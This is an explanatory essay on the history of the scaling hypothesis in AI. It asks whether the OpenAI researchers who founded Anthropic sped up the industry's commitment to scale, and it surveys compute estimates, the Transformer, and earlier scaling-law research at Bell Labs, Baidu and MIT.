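# Whether the Scaling Hypothesis Would Have Spread as Fast Without Its OpenAI Originators

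## Language models, computing power and the events of 2017 to 2022

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making neural networks larger, with more data and computing power, is the main thing needed for much more capable and general AI. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training is the automatic search for good values of those numbers. The claim is older than 2020, but researchers at OpenAI, an AI company, gave it its best-known support that year. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) gave formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its data and the amount of computation used to train it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) presented GPT-3, which was ten times the size of any earlier model of its type. Several of the people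 behind both papers left OpenAI at the end of the year and founded Anthropic, now one of its main competitors.

By 2022 several other developers had trained models larger than GPT-3. If the founders of Anthropic brought forward the industry's commitment to scale, any account of their effect on AI risk should include that, but it would matter little if others were about to do the same anyway.

Few people in 2020 assumed that other developers would follow OpenAI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that GPT-3 was strong evidence for the hypothesis, but called it unpopular and thought it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an arms race.

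### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the scaling-laws experiments. Given the tokens so far, the model then computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, write the probability of a whole passage as a product of these predictions:

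P(X) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₁, X₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The same program can also generate text by picking a next token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating.

Early language models were tables of how often each short sequence of words occurred, from which researchers derived probabilities. Rae and colleagues mention one from 2007 with 300 billion entries, compiled from two trillion tokens, several times as much text as GPT-3 was later trained on. But the tables become inefficient as the sequences get longer, so they can use only a little context. Neural networks replaced them because a network does not need a separate entry for every sequence. It passes the tokens through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are called parameters, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

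Training starts from random parameters. In each step, the model predicts every token in a batch of text from the tokens before it. The training program then works backwards through the same computation to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. GPT-3 went through roughly 100,000 such steps, most of them on batches of 3.2 million tokens.

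This error is called the loss. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it one in a hundred has a loss of 4.61. Researchers report the average over a large body of text that the model did not train on. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard test text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had one of 20.5, which is a fall in loss from about 3.58 to 3.02. Differences in loss that look small can go with large differences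 in what a model can do.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a large and varied body of text. Nobody has to label this text by hand, because the next token in the text is the right answer, so developers can use almost as much of it as they can collect. Until 2020, developers usually followed pretraining with fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on examples of one task. Brown and colleagues wrote that this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. GPT-3 drew attention partly because it could often perform a task after seeing a handful of examples in its input, with no further training.

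### The Transformer

Nearly all the models that matter for this history are Transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this type of network at Google for machine translation. The leading language networks before it were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text in order and carries a running summary from each token to the next. It cannot start on the hundredth token until it has processed the ninety-ninth, so extra chips do little to help it process a text faster.

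The Transformer has no such chain. For every token, each of its layers computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. This operation, called attention, lets any token draw directly on any other, however far apart they are. In a language model, a token may draw only on itself and the tokens before it, since otherwise the model could see the token it is being trained to predict. A second, simpler block then processes each token's result separately. All of this is matrix multiplication, which a layer can do for every position at once and which graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips do very well. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model, which set a new record for English to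 French, in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs.

The design is also easy to enlarge, at least in principle. Kaplan and colleagues approximate the number of parameters in a standard Transformer language model as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and 12 × 96 × 12,288² is about 174 billion. The formula leaves out a small share of the parameters, most of which are in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

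Running such a network is harder than specifying it. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, needed 2.5 tebibytes of memory for the parameters and training data structures of its model Gopher, but each core of its chips had only 16 gibibytes. Its engineers therefore had to split the model across many chips working in step, and they ended up using 4,096. In 2020 a developer who wanted to follow OpenAI needed people who could do this as well as money for the chips.

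### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total arithmetic that a training run performs. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A short argument gives a good estimate of the total for a Transformer. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because it has to work out the effect on the loss of the network's intermediate results as well as of its parameters. That adds 4 FLOP. With C for compute, N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the rule is

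C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP,

also written 3.15E+23. Brown and colleagues report 3.14E+23, because they start from the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine that performed a million billion operations every second would need ten years for the job.

The rule leaves out the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, which Brown and colleagues put at usually under 10 percent of the total for the models they considered. It also leaves out any arithmetic the chips do beyond what the method requires. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.04E+23 FLOP, while Rae and colleagues report 6.31E+23. Their figure includes intermediate results that the chips recomputed to save memory. Published estimates for the same model often differ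 by this much, which matters little when the models being compared differ by a factor of ten.

GPT-3 did stand apart from earlier language models by about that factor. The largest version of T5, a 2019 Google model, took 3.3E+22 FLOP to train, according to OpenAI. But GPT-3 looks less extreme when compared with AI as a whole. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that it used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, and cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. So at least one other laboratory had been able to use nearly this much computing power three years earlier, but had not chosen to use it for predicting text.

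Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on, so the same compute can train models of different sizes. The compute used for GPT-3 could also have trained a model half as large on twice as much text. The compute-optimal split between size and data is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's 2020 estimate of this split favoured very large models trained on relatively little text, and DeepMind revised it substantially in 2022.

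### Dense and sparse models

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token, whereas a sparse model uses only some of them. The usual kind of sparse model is the mixture of experts, in which certain layers contain many alternative blocks (the experts) and a small routing network chooses one or a few of them for each token. A developer can then add experts, and so parameters, with little increase in the arithmetic per token. For a sparse model, N in the rule above must count only the parameters active for each token. A sparse model with a trillion parameters, a tenth of which are active for each token, takes about as much computation to train on a given text as a dense model with 100 billion.

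By 2021 some sparse models had reached trillions of parameters on what Rae and colleagues call "more modest compute budgets". A ranking by parameter count that mixes sparse and dense models is therefore a poor guide to who was spending most on scale. For the same reason, OpenAI's claim that GPT-3 was ten times larger than its predecessors applies only to "non-sparse" models. The word "sparse" is also used to describe attention. Some layers of GPT-3 have sparse attention, in which each token draws only on certain others, but the model counts as dense because it uses all its parameters on every token.

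### The main events

Publication dates are an imperfect guide to who was doing what when, because a company may train a model long before describing it publicly. Gopher appears twice below because its training and publication dates are both known.

- June 2017: Eight researchers at Google published the Transformer.
- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was a direct enlargement of the company's first GPT model, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among the authors of the announcement.
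- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws.
- May 2020: Brown and colleagues published GPT-3.
- November and December 2020: DeepMind trained Gopher, a run of 920 hours, and did not announce it.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. Staff had heard the news earlier that month.
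- Early 2021: The group founded Anthropic. Four of its seven cofounders, by the count of Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, were authors of the scaling-laws paper: Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. All four were also authors of the GPT-3 paper. In May Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million in funding and listed GPT-3 and scaling laws among its team's earlier research.
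- December 2021: DeepMind published Gopher, nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper and a year after the training run.
- March 2022: DeepMind published Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, took the same compute to train, and did better.
- April 2022: Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, in a post by Narang and Chowdhery (2022), *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*.
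- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model that anyone could try without paying. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a research preview to collect feedback from users.

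## What the question asks: which thing spread, and what is imagined away

The order of events does not show how much OpenAI influenced other developers. DeepMind began training Gopher six months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, but it may have been copying OpenAI or may have planned a large model anyway. Distinguishing such cases requires knowing what other developers could have gotten from OpenAI and which people or events the comparison removes from history.

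### The strong and the weak scaling hypothesis

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives the fullest early definition and distinguishes two forms. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers find an architecture that suits many kinds of data and can grow without redesign, such as the attention used in Transformers, they need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge by itself, because it is the easiest way for a network to reduce its error on so many different tasks. On this view, a powerful network is little more than a weak one made larger, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

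The weak scaling hypothesis also gives computing power a large role. Gwern attributes it to DeepMind, though only "as far as I can tell". People who hold it expect general AI to consist of many modules, roughly like a mammalian brain. They expect each module to be very large and expensive, and they think researchers will have to invent and tune the modules one by one. A laboratory that works on this assumption spends heavily on a method once the method has shown promise on a hard problem, as DeepMind did with the game-playing program AlphaZero. It spends the rest of its budget searching for methods. Two laboratories can therefore be equally enthusiastic about computing power and still disagree about whether to train something like GPT-3.

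*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) had made a related claim in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward, looked back over 70 years of AI research. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.

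Gwern mentions the "Bitter Lesson" and the scaling hypothesis almost interchangeably, but they are different claims. Sutton's claim covers any general method that can use more computation, not just neural networks, and includes no estimate of what a given amount of computation will achieve. A reader could accept it without spending more than usual, since computation will get cheaper anyway and it is reasonable to wait. The strong scaling hypothesis adds that a good enough architecture already exists, which is a reason to spend now.

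### Idea, law and commitment

Three things might have spread from OpenAI, and each can spread without the others. The first is the idea, meaning the scaling hypothesis itself. The second is the measured law, such as the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that doubling a model's parameters multiplies its loss by about 0.95 when data and compute are not the limit. The third is the commitment to scale, a developer's decision to put a large share of its money, chips and staff into training much larger models.

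Someone can accept the law and still reject the idea, for example, because the law predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. Gwern connects the two by arguing that a model first learns what is common in text, such as spelling and frequent word pairs, so its remaining errors increasingly involve rare and subtle matters. He gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (bits are the unit of loss when it is calculated with base-2 logarithms). Gwern puts human loss at about 0.7 bits per character and that of the best models more than 0.4 bits higher, which leaves room for many abilities the models did not yet have.

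He says this argument never convinced him before GPT-3. The model might have needed more text than exists, or might have had to be impossibly large. He also knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at the size where they did. A sceptic in 2020 could therefore accept every curve in the scaling-laws paper and still doubt that a bigger model would be worth the money.

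The law does make the decision to spend easier, because a developer can use small training runs to forecast the result of a large one. According to the contribution statement of Brown and colleagues, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and they applied scaling laws to decisions about model and data size. But OpenAI had enlarged its models before it published any such law. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), compared four models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance across tasks rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size, and the largest model still underfitted its training text, meaning it could have learned more from it. These results may have been enough encouragement, even without a scaling law, for a team that already wanted to build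 a larger model.

Commitment is the hardest of these things to observe from outside. A researcher may believe in scale but have no chips. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Gwern counts among the few who foresaw what happened, wrote in 1998 that AI research "must wait for the power to become more affordable", by which he meant a machine costing about $1,000. Whether such a person can act depends on the price. In 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, the image classifier usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, on two graphics cards that listed at $500 each. Almost no individual could afford a run like GPT-3's, at an estimated $5 million, so the number of believers in 2020 is a poor guide to how many would have trained such a model.

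Suppose a laboratory has ten times the computing power that GPT-3 needed and its leaders accept the strong hypothesis, but forty teams share the chips equally. No team can train a model with more than a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The laboratory has the idea and the means but not the commitment, and its publications may look like those of a laboratory whose leaders reject the hypothesis. Google, which divided its chips among many projects, was in a similar position. OpenAI had less computing power than its largest rivals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this as an advantage because it kept the company "small and focused".

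A company may train a very large model for reasons that have little to do with general AI. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used in the field, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. Brown and colleagues list both among the predecessors of GPT-3, by size. But a company that sells chips or rents out computers gains from showing that its hardware can handle a huge model, whether or not the model is useful. One such run is good evidence of engineering skill, and it can help others if the company releases its code. It is weak evidence of a commitment to scale unless the company goes on to train a much larger successor and gives up other projects to pay for it.

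Committing to the idea takes what Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, called "conviction". He said that when researchers dismissed large neural networks, the ideas were all there, but data, computing power and finally conviction were missing. Gwern applied this to 2020, arguing that Google Brain (Google's own AI research group) and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to reproduce GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Part of his evidence was that nobody had followed OpenAI. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, he knew of no new model larger than Microsoft's, leaving sparse models aside. But DeepMind began training Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, the next month. At least in DeepMind's case, he could not safely infer a lack of conviction from public silence, although Gopher does not show when DeepMind's leaders became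 convinced or what convinced them.

### Who did the work

Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah as co-founders of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan, McCandlish and Clark co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and these five are the originators whose influence is in question. The table compares their roles in OpenAI's three main papers on language models with those of their colleagues.

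| Paper | Authors who later founded Anthropic | Other authors with a large part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Radford and colleagues, 2019) | 1 of 6. Dario Amodei shared the senior position with Sutskever. | Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu were joint first authors. |
| Scaling laws (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | 4 of 10. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Brown worked on the Transformer code, and Amodei gave guidance throughout. | Radford worked on both the code and the text data. Rewon Child and Scott Gray worked on the code, Wu and Benjamin Chess on the data. Tom Henighan ran the experiments on recurrent networks. |
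| GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues, 2020) | 5 of 31. Amodei designed and led the research. Brown helped to build the training system and run the experiments. Kaplan and McCandlish supplied the forecasts. Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts. | Benjamin Mann and Nick Ryder built and ran the training with Brown and Amodei. Radford had first shown that language models can learn from a few examples in their input. Sutskever was an early advocate of scaling and advised several of the team. |

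The founders' share of the work grew over time. Radford led the work on the first GPT and was first author on the GPT-2 paper. The founders have the strongest claim to the measured scaling law, where Kaplan and McCandlish led and Sutskever was not an author, and to the management of GPT-3. But no part of the GPT-3 training run depended on the founders alone. Several people who stayed at OpenAI wrote the code that split the model across many chips or tuned the computing clusters, which few people knew how to do in 2020.

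Contribution statements are limited evidence because authors agree on them among themselves, and a phrase like "designed and led" can describe very different amounts of work. They also leave out most management. Daniela Amodei is not an author of any of the three papers, but Hagey reports in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) that she led the language project with Radford. Hagey based the article on interviews with current and former employees of both companies.

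They also don't record who decided how many chips the project got, which is the decision closest to a commitment to scale. According to Huxiu's *十年仇怨与一生的死敌* (2026), a Chinese history of the feud between the two companies, Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to put more than half of its computing power into GPT-2 and GPT-3. The history gives no source for this. If it is true, Amodei was largely responsible for the commitment inside OpenAI. Even so, others had to provide the money, and OpenAI had created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise it.

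The group that left was also larger than the seven founders. Hagey counts nearly a dozen people besides the two Amodeis. Mann, Henighan and Amanda Askell were all working at Anthropic before the end of 2021. Askell had run the human evaluations of GPT-3 with a colleague. Radford and Sutskever remained at OpenAI until 2024. Someone who imagines the founders away has to decide whether to remove Mann too, which matters because he was one of the four people who ran GPT-3's pretraining experiments.

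### Three imagined histories

In the narrowest comparison, the future founders never work at OpenAI, but Sutskever, Radford, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman do. This is close to what happened. By Hagey's account, Brockman tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei for the founding team in 2015. Amodei joined in mid-2016, considered quitting after a dispute about selling advanced AI to governments, and agreed to stay in 2018 only when Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge.

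Without the Amodeis, OpenAI would still have had Radford's language models and a chief scientist who favoured scaling. Brockman, a senior manager, also asked for a role in the language project after the first GPT results, but the Amodeis refused. Daniela Amodei offered to step down as the project's head rather than accept him, and Altman eventually kept him out. Brockman already had experience of scaling from OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 using a very large amount of computing power. He said of that work that "we never seemed to hit a wall". However, Dario Amodei told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. If the Amodeis had not been there, Brockman would probably have joined the language project, but the results are hard to guess.

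Evidence about this history has to come mainly from inside OpenAI, from the author lists above and from what the people who were not founders did on their own. In April 2020, for example, OpenAI released Jukebox, a large music-generating model. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls it a remarkable demonstration of scaling. Radford and Sutskever were among the Jukebox authors, but none of the later founders were. This suggests that the idea would have survived at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone would have measured the law or spent as much on a single language model. OpenAI's models from after 2020 are poorer evidence than they seem, because the people who built them already had the scaling laws and GPT-3 to work from.

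A much larger change is to imagine that OpenAI never existed, which removes GPT-2 and ChatGPT as well as the 2020 papers. The relevant evidence is then what Google, DeepMind and others were doing or planning by themselves. The best evidence predates OpenAI's publications. GPT existed from 2018 onwards, so a large model from 2021 does not show what its developer would have done without GPT.

Imagining OpenAI away also means deciding where its staff would have worked. Dario Amodei was a researcher at Google in early 2016, and Sutskever had left Google to help start OpenAI. Had they stayed, some of the strongest believers in scale would have been working for a company with one of the largest supplies of chips. They might not have been allowed to use those chips, though. Gwern thought Google Brain was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for such a speculative expense.

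In the remaining scenario, OpenAI does everything it did except publish. It still commits to scale on the same date, and only the dates when other developers commit can change. The relevant evidence is when those developers started their projects, whether they set out to copy GPT-3, and how much they took from the published details.

If OpenAI had kept its work secret, the effect would have depended on what exactly it hid. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is "some 50% of his way toward that answer", and that others would then need only a few years to build a bomb. Gwern says the GPT-3 paper attracted remarkably little interest from researchers at first, and that the public noticed the model only when OpenAI let some people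 use it. If OpenAI had withheld the paper but still offered the model to customers, its rivals would have learned the most important fact anyway, which was that such a model could be built. If it had hidden the model too, it would have lost the revenue that was supposed to pay for larger ones.

But the comparison with the bomb is imperfect, because nobody could doubt that the bomb worked, whereas many researchers did not see GPT-3 as a step towards general AI. People change their plans after a demonstration only if they accept what it demonstrates. So Wiener's argument is more persuasive for the engineering of a large model, which GPT-3 plainly showed to be feasible, than for the scaling hypothesis.

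### Pre-emption and the missing date

A common reply is that someone else would have done it. Philosophers of causation call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced later. In the standard example, two people throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, and the second flies through the space where the bottle had been. It would be odd to deny that the first stone broke the bottle, but it only made the bottle break a fraction of a second sooner.

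The reply therefore concedes that there was an effect on timing and leaves its size open. Let T₁ be the date at which the industry committed itself to scale, and T₂ the date at which it would have done so without the originators. The difference they made to the date is

delay = T₂ − T₁

Showing that someone would have done it shows only that T₂ exists. The delay could still have been a month or ten years. A month would hardly matter for AI risk, but in ten years governments and safety researchers might have done a good deal.

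The second developer must also have been ready to act independently of the first. If DeepMind decided to train Gopher because its researchers had read the GPT-3 paper, then Gopher resulted from OpenAI's work and isn't evidence of what would have happened without it. If DeepMind had decided earlier, Gopher counts as an independent effort that was already under way. Multiple discovery is when independent groups reach the same result at about the same time, and diffusion is when methods or know-how spread from one developer to another. Both produce similar models with similar dates.

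Several potential successors should shorten the delay, but only if they decide independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three companies has a one-in-three chance of committing to scale in any given year. The chance that at least one commits in a given year is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent, and the average wait is about 1.4 years, compared with three years for a single company. But if all three hold back for the same reason, such as a shared belief among their researchers that larger networks will soon stop improving, they will tend to change their minds together. In the extreme case they behave like one company, and the average wait is again three years. So the number of laboratories that could have afforded GPT-3 in 2020 is not enough to show that the delay would have been short.

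The falling price of computation makes a very long delay less likely. Sutton's and Moravec's arguments apply here, because the same training run costs less each year and so takes less conviction to approve. At some point a run of GPT-3's size becomes an ordinary experiment that a curious team can do without asking its directors. Someone would therefore probably have found out what such a model can do. But that doesn't mean a company would then have spent a hundred times as much on the next one, as a commitment to scale requires.

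The answer can also differ for the idea, the law and the commitment. The idea was in print well before 2020, so the originators can at most have affected how many people believed it. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published an early form of the law in 2017. The commitment has no such clear forerunner, and how long it would have been delayed depends on which history one imagines. If only the founders had been missing, their colleagues would have been best placed to take over, because they had the code, the chips and the earlier models. If OpenAI and everyone in it had vanished, only outsiders would have been left, and the delay should have been at least as long. But if OpenAI's staff had worked elsewhere, with Amodei and Sutskever still at Google and able to use its chips, the commitment might have come sooner than at an OpenAI without the founders.

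## Who found before 2020 that performance rises predictably with scale

The measured law relating performance to scale had more predecessors than anything else OpenAI published in 2020. Researchers had long drawn learning curves, which plot a program's error against the amount of data it learned from. By the end of 2019, at least three groups had fitted formulas that could forecast the result of a large training run from smaller ones. If such a formula were enough to make a company spend heavily on scale, another company should have done so before OpenAI.

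### Learning curves from 1993 to 2017

In 1993 Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, wanted to save computer time. Training a network on all the available examples was slow, and many designs did not deserve it. In *Learning Curves* they trained networks to read handwritten digits, using only part of the data, and fitted the error on new examples with a formula of this form:

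error ≈ a + b / n^α

Here n is the number of training examples, and a, b and α are constants estimated from the small runs. The second term is a power law, so it shrinks by the same proportion every time n doubles. The constant a is the error that would remain however much data the network had. The Bell Labs group used two such curves to predict which of two networks would do better on the full data, which let them avoid large runs. OpenAI later used formulas of this kind to plan its largest run.

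Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft studied the same question for language in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "to", "two" and "too". Researchers usually used a million words or fewer to train programs for this task. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, and all four methods they tried were still improving. They suggested that the field might do better to spend its money on collecting text than on inventing algorithms.

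In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, made the general argument that simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. Their main example was a collection of a trillion words that Google had released. The essay reports no new scaling curve. Senior people at Google were thus arguing for scale eleven years before GPT-3, but they meant more data for simple models, such as tables of word sequences, and not ever larger networks.

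In 2017, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained neural networks on up to 300 million labelled images. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, they reported that performance on tasks such as finding objects in a picture rose logarithmically with the number of images, and that larger networks gained more from the extra data. A logarithmic formula cannot hold forever, because accuracy would eventually pass 100 percent. Their subsets ran from 10 million to 300 million images, and over a thirtyfold range it is hard to tell a logarithm from a power law with a small exponent.

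### Baidu's power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), at the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, went much further in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They tested whether one kind of curve would appear in tasks as different as translating German to English, predicting the next word or character, classifying photographs, and recognizing speech.

For each task, the researchers took a leading type of network and a large training set. They divided the data into subsets, each about twice as large as the last, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. At each size, they searched for the network that did best on data held back from training. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

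In every task, the error of the best network fell as a power law with the amount of data, which is the Bell Labs formula without the constant. The table gives the exponent α for each task. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data if the curve continues, and the last column gives this multiple. The tasks use different measures of error, so comparisons between them are rough.

| Task | Largest training set | Exponent α | Data needed to halve the error |
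|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | About 130 million tokens in each language | 0.128 | About 220 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 40 percent of a billion-word collection | 0.066 | About 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 4 percent of the same collection | 0.094 | About 1,600 times as much |
| Classifying photographs | About 800,000 photographs | 0.309 | About 9 times as much |
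| Speech recognition | 11,940 hours of speech | 0.299 | About 10 times as much |

A better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. In word prediction, two kinds of recurrent network with quite different structures had almost the same exponent. An improved design therefore brings a single gain, while scaling up the data and the network brings the same proportional gain each time. This is close to the strong scaling hypothesis. The best network size was also predictable. For word prediction, it grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so ten times the data required a network about five times as large.

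The power law does not hold for very small or very large amounts of data. With very little data a network only guesses, and with enough data the error must stop falling, for example because some labels are wrong. Hestness and colleagues never reached that point in a real task. Their equipment limited the experiments, since the largest networks often did not fit in a GPU's memory and the longest runs took six weeks.

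Hestness and colleagues advised researchers to compare designs on small data sets, enlarge the best one, and suspect a fault in the training if a large run departed from the predicted curve. Companies could use the curves to decide whether to collect more data and to estimate how much computing power a performance target would require. Chip designers could trade some accuracy for speed, since a larger network would recover the loss. The researchers also stressed "the importance of continued computational scaling", but they did not propose a single giant language model and wrote nothing about general AI.

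Hestness and colleagues' language results were, if anything, discouraging. Theorists had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and language had the lowest exponent of all the tasks. The team concluded that language models would "require significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy", and that the possible gains were immense if someone found a way to make the curve steeper. That conclusion called for new ideas, and the curve was a reason to buy chips only for someone who already expected small reductions in loss to bring large new abilities.

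There is little sign that the paper changed anyone's budget. When it came out in December 2017, Baidu was already breaking up the group that might have used it. According to 成 (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？*, the laboratory's head, Andrew Ng, left in March of that year, and a few months later Baidu merged its Silicon Valley laboratory into its self-driving division and other units. OpenAI's first GPT, released the following June, had 117 million parameters, fewer than the largest speech network in the Baidu experiments. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended the Baidu curves to estimate how much data and how large a network each task would need to reach a target accuracy, and language again needed the most data. Nobody at Baidu trained the networks it described before GPT-3 appeared.

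### A formula for data and model size together

A company planning a large run needs to know what a particular network will achieve with a particular amount of data. The Baidu curves could not tell it that, because each point on them was the result of a search for the best network at that size. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, supplied the missing formula in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's scaling-laws paper. In its simplest form it is

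error ≈ a / n^α + b / m^β + c

with n for the amount of data, m for the number of parameters, and the other letters for constants fitted to each task. If the network is too small, the second term dominates and more data hardly helps. If the data runs short, the first term dominates and a larger network hardly helps. An adjustment makes the formula level off at random guessing for very small networks. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper used the same simple form in 2022.

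Rosenfeld and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. They enlarged each network by one fixed rule and kept all other settings the same, so they never had to search for new settings at large scale. They then fitted the formula to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and used it to predict the performance of the rest. On the main image and text datasets, the mean and the spread of the relative prediction errors were both under 5 percent.

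The largest language network that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested was a Transformer variant with 41 million parameters, not counting its word embeddings, trained on 100 million words. GPT-3 was more than 4,000 times as large, so a developer relying on their formula at that size would have had to extrapolate far beyond their measurements.

### Amodei at Baidu and the "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei had seen the pattern at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory three years before the 2017 paper. Kantrowitz reports in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025) that Baidu gave Ng $100 million for AI research and that Amodei, whose background was in biology, joined in November 2014. Gregory Diamos, later one of Hestness's co-authors, had read code Amodei wrote at Stanford and had urged the team to hire him.

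Amodei gave his fullest account of this period to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023). Baidu wanted the best speech recognition system it could get and supplied plenty of data and GPUs. Amodei tried the simplest experiments he could think of, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer, or adding new data and repeating it less. "I just saw these very consistent patterns," he said. He called it "almost like beginner's luck", because he did not know that others thought differently. At first he assumed the pattern held only for speech.

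Amodei and Diamos co-wrote the paper on the Deep Speech 2 system. Hestness and colleagues cite it as showing power-law gains from more data for a network of 68 million parameters. Diamos told Kantrowitz that the scaling pattern was "the most significant discovery I've seen in my life".

Amodei says two things convinced him that the link between scale and performance he had seen in speech was general. Shortly before OpenAI started, Ilya Sutskever told him that the models "just want to learn", which he took to mean the pattern was broad. He also saw it between 2014 and 2017 in other areas, including the video game Dota and robotics. Radford's work on the first GPT later persuaded him that language was the place to apply it.

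This account can support either side of the counterfactual. If a newcomer could find the pattern within months by adjusting a few settings, others with the same equipment should have found it too, and at Baidu they did. But Amodei also said that most researchers were "very focused on solving the problem in front of them". In robotics, for example, they took the shortage of data as evidence that scaling did not work, whereas he saw the usual trend in the data that existed. Few of the many people with access to such curves drew a general conclusion from them.

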